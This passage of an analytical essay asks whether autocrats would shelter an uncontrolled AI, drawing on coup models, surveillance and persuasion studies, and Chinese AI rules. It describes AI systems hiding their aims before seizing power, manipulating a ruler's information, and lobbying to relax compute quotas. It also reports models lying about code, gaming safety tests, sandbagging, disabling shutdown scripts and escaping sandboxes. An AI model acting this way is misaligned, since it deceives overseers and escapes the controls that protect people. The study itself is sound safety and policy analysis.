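The left side is the value of a coup and the right side is the value of staying loyal. McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.30 in their graphs. If the army is also four times as strong as the guards, a coup has an 80% chance of success. Against a weak enemy (T = 1), a coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 and loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so the general rebels. Against a strong enemy (T = 4), a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 and loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so he stays loyal.

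In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can keep his general loyal by adjusting the army's resources. He should also appoint the most competent general and give him fewer resources, which costs less than supplying an incompetent one generously. McMahon and Slantchev explicitly disagree with Egorov and Sonin on this point. Coups happen in their model when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who believes the enemy is strong builds up the army, and if the enemy turns out to be weak, the general has the means to rebel and little to fear afterwards. A ruler who wrongly believes the enemy is weak avoids a coup but may lose to the enemy.

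The case for acceptance is stronger in one situation, when foreign governments are hunting an escaped AI that has nowhere to run except its host's data centres. If it overthrew the ruler, it would face those governments without his diplomats and perhaps without his army. The ruler could reasonably think that this common enemy made r smaller.

But the effect depends on c, the cost of attempting a coup. If c is zero, the enemy's strength reduces the value of a coup and the value of loyalty in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the decision. The general in the example then rebels even when the enemy is strong, because a coup is worth 0.40 and loyalty still only 0.125. A human plotter has to split his own army, whereas an AI system might attempt a coup at very little cost. The ruler could still make loyalty more valuable, for example by giving the system most of the computing power it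 wanted, but that would also make the system stronger.

The ruler would probably also know less than the AI about the threats he faced, and in the model this gap in knowledge leads to coups. If the AI read intercepted messages and assessed his enemies for him, it could exaggerate the danger to obtain more chips.

The AI could also betray the ruler without seizing power. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can decline to stop an uprising. A competent army often survives the fall of a regime, so it may have little reason to save the ruler. An AI with copies in other countries would be even safer, since it could outlast the state as well as the regime.

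### Replacing people who might refuse

The other half of the calculation is q − p, the protection that the AI provides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, notes that even dictators need soldiers who will fire, civil servants who will carry out decisions and workers who will keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse. AI systems that matched or exceeded human experts, together with autonomous weapons and robots, could replace these people with a workforce loyal to one person, which no tank or fighter aircraft can do.

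In October 2025, after weeks of protests over hardship and power cuts, a military coup removed Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, as Africanews reported in *Madagascar's president joins growing list of ousted leaders* (2025). A president whose security forces were obedient machines would not have had to worry about which side they would take. Davidson and his co-authors add that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. By the same logic, a ruler might not need to replace his whole army, since a modest automated force in the capital could be enough to deter it.

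The report, published in early 2025, describes AI far more capable than the systems of that time. Much of it concerns people trying to seize power, including in democracies. It analyzes what the technology would allow, so it offers no direct evidence of how dictators behave.

Better evidence of demand comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local police bought more facial-recognition AI after political unrest. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports. They searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies.

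When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A common cause, such as a local economic boom, could have driven both. To address this, the researchers also estimated the effect using unrest predicted from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, which supports the view that unrest caused the purchases.

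They again used weather to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police forces that bought more AI also went on to hire fewer officers, and a larger share of their hires took skilled desk jobs, which is a small, real example of AI replacing the people a regime depends on.

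The buyers were local agencies, not Xi Jinping, and facial recognition only identifies people and does not act on its own. The study is strong evidence that officials in an autocracy turn to AI when they feel threatened, and fairly good evidence that AI helps them, but it provides no evidence that they would accept a system that might disobey.

### How much protection would AI provide?

Some political scientists think AI protects rulers less than this suggests. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) focus on systems that predict who will cause trouble, which need a threshold for calling someone a threat. A low threshold flags innocent people and angers them, while a high one misses real opponents.

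Because dissidents are rare, even an accurate surveillance system produces mostly false alarms. In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It finds nearly all ten, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. The police must ignore most of the alarms or waste time on them. Citizens also learn to use coded language or leave their phones at home, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors, so the central government could hardly trust the information in such a system. In 2022, for example, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

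Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising despite its surveillance. This does not contradict the results in *AI-tocracy*, because dissent might have risen faster without the technology. In Iran, cameras did not prevent enormous protests in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

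Their claim that better AI cannot solve the problem goes too far. In their example, a system that was 99.99% accurate would flag about 100 innocent people instead of 10,000, and AI agents could investigate each case before involving a human officer. The system would still make errors, but a ruler does not need perfect predictions.

A ruler would also face far fewer false alarms if he monitored only his own elite instead of the whole population. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures that McMahon and Slantchev cite. Suppose that five of a country's 500 senior officers are plotting. A system with 99% accuracy would flag the five plotters and about five loyal officers. That accuracy would be difficult to reach, because coup plots are rare and the plotters are careful, but many dictators have carried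 out purges on much weaker evidence. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves accept that AI works well for identifying known individuals.

The Iranian case may even strengthen the argument for acceptance. If the regime's survival depended on men who were willing to shoot, a ruler in that position would gain more from an AI that could do their work than from better cameras.

### An AI that does not obey

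A serious objection to using this evidence is that the AI in these studies follows orders, or at least its owners expect it to. The Chinese police bought products they expected to control, and the workforce that Davidson and his co-authors describe is dangerous because it never refuses its leader. An AI that the government could not control might refuse to fire on a crowd, or demand more chips before doing so. The ruler would have replaced soldiers of uncertain loyalty with an AI that might also disobey, and lost the main advantage of automation.

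Davidson and colleagues think people are less likely to use an AI for a coup if it is obviously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users do not share. They worry more about an AI that hides its aims, helps someone into power and later takes that power for itself. In that case the user has misjudged r, probably by treating it as zero.

The objection also shows that the original calculation is incomplete. It compares the uncontrolled AI with no AI at all, but a ruler in 2026 has other choices. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. Carrozza and her co-authors describe surveillance packages that governments can buy ready-made, and think these make the most difference in countries that never built a large apparatus of control. In those same countries, a weak ruler might otherwise be tempted by an escaped system.

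Suppose an obedient model would reduce the threatened ruler's risk from 15% to 10%. The uncontrolled system leaves him at 13%, so he should choose the obedient one. With an r of 8%, the uncontrolled system is worth having only if it cuts the danger from human rivals by at least eight points more than the obedient model does. He would have to believe it could do so before testing it.

A ruler who already depends on an AI when it stops obeying has more reason to keep it. The Chinese police hired fewer officers after they bought AI. If a ruler had gone further and dismissed much of his security service, switching the AI off would leave him weaker than he was before he installed it. His risk without the system might now be 25% instead of 15%. With p still at 5%, he would tolerate a takeover risk of up to 20%, twice his original limit. An obedient replacement would help only if he could install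 it before his rivals noticed the gap. A ruler who would have refused an uncontrolled AI from abroad could decide to keep one of his own.

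## The case that a reluctant ruler could still be deceived or captured

The cases for refusal and for acceptance both depend on the ruler understanding the offer, which he may not. An AI system could appear obedient until the state depended on it, or it could gain a wary ruler's trust and then shape what he believed about everyone else. A deceived ruler is a host only in a loose sense, because he does not know that nobody controls the system. If he has been captured, he may know this but already rely on the system to tell him whether it matters.

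### How a suspicious ruler becomes a puppet

Harari expects dictators to fear any power they cannot control, but in a passage from *Nexus* that Newwz Space reposted, he says they are probably the weakest spot in humanity's defences against AI. He writes that an AI could seize power more easily by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius" than by breaking out of a laboratory.

The argument starts from the concentration of power. In a dictatorship, one person's orders can move the army, the police and the treasury. The ruler has good reason to distrust the people around him, so an AI adviser with no family or faction is attractive. He gives it more reports to read and more decisions to prepare. Eventually most of what he knows comes through the AI, and he signs orders that it has in effect chosen. SuperSummary gives two reasons why he might not stop in time. A regime that treats its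 leader as infallible may extend the same faith to a machine, and any institution strong enough to check the AI would also limit the ruler.

Tiberius, the second Roman emperor, went through something similar with a human adviser. He distrusted the Senate and much of his own family, and relied on Sejanus, who commanded his bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard. In AD 26 Tiberius left Rome and soon settled on the island of Capri. Soldiers carried his letters, so Sejanus could influence much of what Tiberius learned about the capital. Sejanus used treason trials against his rivals, including the emperor's relatives.

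Tiberius eventually freed himself. According to the ancient historian Josephus, his sister-in-law Antonia got a letter to him that exposed Sejanus. In AD 31 the emperor secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was executed the day it was read. Tiberius needed a private channel for the warning and another officer whom the Guard would obey. A ruler whose messages and military orders all passed through one AI system might have neither.

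In the Spotmedia interview, Harari contrasts this with the United States, where an AI that had learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. One reply is that elected leaders can be manipulated too, and some of their most dangerous powers need little outside approval. For example, a president can order a military strike long before a court or committee looks into it. The checks would also be weaker than they look if legislators, judges and journalists all took advice from the same few AI models.

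Still, an elected leader's opponents can ask in public which system he relies on, and they can remove him without a coup. Harari's contrast holds as a matter of degree, and it also applies among dictatorships. An AI would have to win over more people in a party leadership that meets and votes than under a personalist ruler.

### Bad news that stops on the way up

A ruler can refuse to host an uncontrolled system only if somebody tells him it is uncontrolled. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) describes why such news often doesn't reach authoritarian rulers. Democratic leaders learn, however imperfectly, whether their policies work from elections, a free press and an opposition. An authoritarian ruler silences these sources to protect his position and then has to rely on what his officials choose to report.

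China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials did not use the system. They punished the doctor who first reported the illness and kept announcing that there were no new cases until important local political meetings had ended. In Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved people from their homes into city apartments to improve the statistics. Xi later acknowledged flaws in the campaign.

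An engineer who discovered that a ministry's AI system was evading correction would be in much the same position as the Wuhan doctor. His superiors, who had promised results from the project, might call the problem a software fault and hope to fix it quietly. A ruler far up the hierarchy could then sincerely oppose uncontrolled AI without knowing that his own government was running such a system.

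The harshest rulers may be the least informed. In Egorov and Sonin's newer model, set out in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a dictator who prefers loyal subordinates makes more bad decisions, and better-informed officials have no chance to stop them. He can end up in an "informational bubble" even if he is rational and the regime has well-developed institutions. The brutality that makes a ruler value obedience, and so dislike a disobedient AI, also makes him less likely to learn that his own AI is disobedient.

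AI will not necessarily correct a ruler's false beliefs. Farrell and his co-authors argue that a system trained on arrest records to find dissidents will learn whom the police already suspect, then appear to confirm their suspicions. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang 2024) finds a related problem in the text used to train language models. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, where censors and propagandists shape the internet. Baidu Baike, the government-backed encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, against about 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. When users asked ChatGPT why Mao Zedong was a great leader, it praised him more in Chinese than in English.

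A ruler's domestic model may therefore repeat official claims to him, which could make a foreign system more attractive. Suppose an escaped AI, trained mostly on uncensored sources, correctly told him which governors were inventing their harvest figures. After twenty such reports, he might well believe a twenty-first that falsely accused a loyal general. No study has tested this, but human double agents earn trust this way, and the method requires little persuasive skill.

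Farrell and his co-authors were sceptical about that skill. They observed that algorithms struggled to make people buy one product instead of a nearly identical one, and argued that they would probably do much worse at changing political beliefs. They were writing before ChatGPT, and experiments have since shown that they were right only in some conditions.

### Two experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well leading AI models and several groups of people persuaded volunteers across 18,978 conversations. Each volunteer rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The study compared the change in these ratings with the change among volunteers who had chatted about something nonpolitical.

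| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win £1,000. After another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind it. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Without those limits, it wrote about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54.

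The volume of claims seems to explain most of the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and volunteers who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

The AI also changed what people did. In a separate experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

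Influence on a ruler would be less open than this, and the evidence that covert persuasion works is much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in ordinary life. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used a normal chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

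The covert campaign moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, these shifts would have been worth roughly 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot found few chances to raise basic income and mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, and those who did moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations.

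People also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one, and they were less willing to keep using it.

### From volunteers to a guarded ruler

None of these people was a dictator, and a ruler could be harder to influence in some ways and easier in others. The covert chatbot had little chance to raise its subject because people mostly asked it about other things. A ruler's security adviser would discuss threats and appointments every day, so that obstacle would largely disappear.

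More opportunities to persuade might not be enough, though. Velez and colleagues predicted from earlier conversations which participants would give the chatbot the most openings. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved somewhat more than those who had not (0.060 standard deviations versus 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Harari's argument depends on trust and long acquaintance making an AI much more influential, and so far this experiment offers little support for that.

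A ruler would also have more to lose than a study volunteer, who gives up nothing by changing his mind about a policy. A ruler who trusts the wrong adviser may die. Shifting a stranger's opinion by 13 points on a 100-point scale is much easier than persuading a ruler to hand over his army. Hackenburg and colleagues found a smaller advantage for AI among people who already knew more about the issue, 5.4 points compared with 7.0. A dictator who has known his generals for thirty years may be hard to mislead about their characters, but he knows much less about the contents of ten million intercepted messages.

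Those messages are the more likely means of capture. Participants in both experiments could look up basic income or government policy elsewhere, but a ruler may have no independent way to check an AI's account of what his officers said on the telephone. The covert chatbot had to argue against participants' views, whereas an AI that told a paranoid ruler his defence minister was plotting would be confirming something he already half believed. The experiments did not test an adviser that both supplies the facts and exploits existing suspicions, so the small effect of the covert campaign is weak evidence about how dangerous such an adviser would be.

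### Whether his engineers could warn him

A sensible ruler would have engineers test a system before he relied on it. They might place it in an invented situation, such as an impending shutdown, and watch what it does. But the system may detect signs that it is being tested. If it behaves well only then, it could pass and still act differently in a ministry.

The engineers could keep watching the system after it passed. Developers commonly use one AI agent to check another's actions and written reasoning, because they cannot yet guarantee that these systems will behave as intended. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests of new models and concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

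A model that recognises a test does not always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that were hiding bad behaviour from examiners. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

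*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a less reassuring result from a task that tempts a model to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

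The same post describes how Fable 5.2 briefly fooled an attentive tester, peralice. Automatic graders had marked some of the model's answers as cheating, but peralice first assumed that the graders were faulty because the model's explanations sounded honest. The tester then compared the explanations with the code and found that the model had lied about its code. A state with few AI specialists might have nobody able to make that comparison, or nobody willing to tell the minister the result.

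Chinese models increasingly present the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) describes tests by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Within a few months, these companies' models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones.

These findings make a good test result weaker evidence of safety, though they do not show that a dangerous system would fool a competent team. A ruler who wants the system to work will be tempted to treat a good result as proof of safety.

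### Limits that do not depend on honesty

Engineers could also restrict what the system can do, whatever its intentions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a commentary on rules that three Chinese government bodies issued in May 2026, attributes this view to many Chinese experts. They think Americans who fear runaway agents assume the agents would have unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, they argue, people can impose compute quotas, spending ceilings and access permissions, and can switch a system off. The commentary does not name these experts, so it is hard to judge how common the view is or whether it reaches the leadership.

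Limits such as quotas are a good answer to deception because they restrict a lying system as firmly as an honest one. A ruler who had imposed them from the beginning would not need to know whether the AI was loyal.

But people set the AI's limits and can relax them. A system that could not break its quota could ask for a larger one and argue persuasively that the ministry would gain from it. Officials whose careers depended on its results would have reason to agree. A quota that grows by a tenth every month more than triples in a year, although no single increase looks alarming. Persuasion matters more here than in a conversation with the ruler, because each request needs only one willing official.

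Technical barriers can also fail. They did before the Hugging Face incident, at a company with far more expertise than most governments. The developers could still have switched off the machines, which supports the Chinese experts' most important point. But even if the model has no copies elsewhere, the ability to shut it down protects a ruler only if the person who controls the switch still wants to use it.

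### Rivals and gatekeepers

The argument about hidden bad news leaves out the rivalry among officials, which helps protect dictators. Officials conceal their own failures, but they are usually eager to report each other's. If the interior ministry's AI stopped obeying, military intelligence would have a strong reason to tell the ruler.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of four rival agencies has a 30% chance of noticing the problem and reporting it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 76%. If all four use the same AI to analyse their information, they may all miss the same thing, and that chance could fall close to 30%. To keep this protection, a ruler would have to give some agencies a different AI or none at all.

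The ruler would also have to believe the warning. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that the system is uncontrolled. A rival agency would denounce the system 80% of the time if it were uncontrolled, but also 40% of the time if it were controlled, because the agency wants the interior ministry's budget. After hearing the denunciation, he should put the risk at only about 10%. He learns little from each accusation because he has encouraged his agencies to accuse one another.

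Stalin was among the most suspicious rulers of the twentieth century, but in 1941 he distrusted the people who were telling him the truth. Soviet intelligence sent him many warnings that Germany was about to attack, some of them from Richard Sorge, a well-placed spy in Tokyo. Stalin suspected a British plot to drag him into the war, and he dismissed the warnings as disinformation until Germany invaded on 22 June.

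Rulers can protect themselves more simply by controlling who reaches them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly persuasive AI may never reach the people it is supposed to persuade. A dictator could refuse to talk to the system and instead read a one-page printed summary of its advice each morning. Their results suggest that this would help, since the AI lost its lead over people when it could not write quickly and at length, though it was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. But the aide who prepared the page would talk to the AI every day and decide what the ruler saw of its advice, much as Sejanus did with the letters to Capri.

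## Do China's and Russia's AI rules show fear of AI that acts?

If authoritarian rulers fear AI agents enough to refuse to host one they can't control, some of that fear should appear in their AI rules. China's rules are detailed enough to check. Russia has legislated much less, and its leaders have talked mainly about values and foreign influence.

### What a chatbot may tell the Chinese public

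China's main regulation for chatbots is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, wrote it with six other government bodies. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. Their services must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes separatism or damages the country's image.

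A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The company is legally responsible for its model's output. If any of that output is illegal, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from.

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a test for generative AI services in February 2024. It became the basis of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, harm to individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

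The company prepares at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also prepares 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. Because the permitted questions include China's political system, history and national heroes, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

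Nearly everything in this test concerns words. The 2024 document asks providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, but sets no pass mark for any of these.

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes a rise in enforcement to the labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the products the CAC punished for labelling violations included Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator.

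China's rules on human-like AI followed in 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version bans virtual-partner services for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. According to a University of Cologne blog, providers must also show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, display pop-up warnings to users who seem dependent, and offer an easy way to leave. Providers need a security assessment when they launch a service, make a major technical change, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

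So Chinese regulators worry about AI that manipulates people's emotions, as an adviser might manipulate a ruler's. But they wrote these rules to protect customers, especially children and the elderly, not officials who take advice from a government system.

### The exemption for systems the public never uses

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. These rules require no filing for a bank's internal assistant or for a model that a laboratory trains but never releases.

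Military systems are even further outside China's AI rules. China's Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. Other laws, such as those on state secrets, still apply to a secret government project, but the rules on what AI may say don't apply to a system that talks only to a few officials with security clearance.

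### China's rules for AI that acts

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued the Implementation Opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs has translated in full. The Opinions call for boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. They do not say which decisions belong in each group, but a police department, for example, might reserve arrests for officers, have them approve each request for bank records, and let the agent sort incoming reports. The Opinions also say that users must know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say.

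An uncontrolled AI system could not meet that last condition. The Opinions also name "loss of operational control" as a security risk and call for tools that can detect, block and reverse an agent's improper behaviour. They also propose platforms on which each agent would have a digital identity that records its developer and how it is deployed. An escaped agent could not register truthfully, so if China built such a register and made it compulsory, the agent would find it harder to hide on Chinese networks without the government's knowledge. The government could still shelter one deliberately.

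A binding duty would be stronger evidence of fear than a recommendation. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Opinions as requiring developers to improve their ability to stop improper agent behaviour. The translated text is softer. It mostly uses the verbs "research", "explore" and "encourage", and its security provisions set no fines or deadlines. Chinese ministries normally create enforceable duties through numbered orders with titles such as "measures" or "provisions". They use "opinions" to tell officials and industry which way policy is going.

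The firmest item in the Opinions is on sensitive sectors, where regulators are to decide which uses of agents are allowed and use filing, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations" and standards. This could lead to strict control, but its force depends on other rules, some of which do not exist yet. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely largely on companies to assess themselves.

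Much of the document promotes agents. Geopolitechs notes that it covers manufacturing, energy, finance, courts, public security and government approvals, and sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Leaders who simply feared AI that acts would be unlikely to encourage their police and judges to use it. Chinese leaders seem confident that they can keep agents obedient, but that doesn't mean they would tolerate disobedient ones.

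More specific standards may follow. Concordia AI describes a 90-page report in which a major standards body identifies 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards. China's parliament has moved more cautiously. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. China has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws rather than pass a separate AI law.

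### Loss of control in the official frameworks

TC260 has gone furthest in describing how AI might escape human control. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden jump in intelligence to this scenario and adopted a principle of "preventing loss of control". In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, a Shanghai researcher called the change a "major leap" because the aim was now to keep the technology under human control, not just to prevent risks.

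TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, replaces some of this speculation with reported cases. It describes models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 warns that such behaviour could defeat safety limits and help a model evade human intervention.

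The framework treats cyberattacks by agents as a separate danger. TC260 says an agent with a legitimate task could form the intention to attack and, in a severe case, cause a large security incident without warning. A nine-page appendix covers how to manage agent risks. The preface also raises the question of whether self-improving AI will develop faster than people can predict or control.

An AI that resists shutdown, deceives its testers and seizes resources is close to what a host would have to accept, so Chinese officials cannot plausibly claim to have overlooked the danger. State media have also explained it to the public. CCTV News' *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report on AI that "crosses the line", covered the Hugging Face incident at length. Liu Dian of Fudan University called the incident a jailbreak and warned that agents could in principle reach police systems or disrupt city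 traffic lights. The broadcaster stressed that the incident happened in the United States, but Chinese models have escaped too. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a British testing sandbox in August.

But the framework is guidance. Chinese legal scholar Wen Yuheng told China Daily it is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), another state media report, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. TC260 also names innovation and development as the "first priority" (第一要务).

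The earlier framework had the same standing. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Sheehan and Singer find growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 version, alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. They treat the framework as a guide to what Chinese policy advisers think and a possible preview of later standards and regulations.

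China's main legally binding documents on AI mostly concern what AI says, while its main documents on what AI does are mostly advice.

| Document | In force or issued | Main subject | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Content offered to the public | Binding |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Marking AI-generated content | Binding |
| National testing standard | November 2025 | Training data and answers | Recommended, but important for filing |
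| Rules on human-like AI | 2026 | Dependence and manipulation | Binding |
| Implementation Opinions on agents | May 2026 | Actions and permissions | Policy guidance |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | All AI risks, including loss of control | Guidance |

This may only reflect timing. Chatbots reached the Chinese public three years before agents did, and Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, describes the newer documents as an attempt to fill gaps the Interim Measures left. TC260's 2024 test began as technical guidance and later became a national standard. If the agent rules harden in the same way, the table could look quite different in two years. For now, a company more clearly risks punishment for an unlabelled video than for an agent its engineers cannot switch off.

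Not all Chinese advisers consider loss of control urgent. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That was before the escapes of summer 2026, but CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers still largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

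### Xi Jinping on human control

Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. In November 2024 he and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". He repeated the point at the White House on 24 September, as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His premier, Li Qiang, told an earlier Shanghai conference that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

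The phrase does not specify which humans. A democratic audience may take it to mean people in general, but in a one-party state the party's leaders control everything important. On that reading, Xi's statement closely matches Harari's prediction. Xi would object to an AI that answered to nobody, but not to an enormously powerful one that answered to the party.

The statements also serve purposes other than safety. They present China as the responsible power while Donald Trump resists limits on AI, and they fit with rapid development. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top officials, compared AI to a car that nobody can confidently drive fast without working brakes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reads the speech as a warning against unrestrained competition, which it was, but the comparison also presents control as a way to go faster.

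*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong essay, argues that American leaders are unlikely to believe such speeches while China's leading AI companies have weak safety and transparency practices. It argues that a binding Chinese law would be more convincing, and that the party has a selfish reason to pass one because an AI catastrophe would harm China's rulers too.

Inside China, however, a leader's phrase can matter without being law. Officials repeat it, build programmes around it and avoid openly contradicting it. A provincial governor or a state company would take a serious political risk by sheltering an AI that had escaped its developers. The statements restrain Xi much less, since he could decide that a particular system was under human control. Colleagues on the party's top committees might object, but only if his personal rule has left them enough power.

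Diplomacy adds a small obstacle. Xinhua's *综述丨前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026) reported that China and the United States agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If the Chinese government were secretly hosting an escaped American system, it would have to lie to the United States through that channel. States have told such lies before, but this one would hurt China if Washington discovered it.

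### Russia's concern with values and foreign influence

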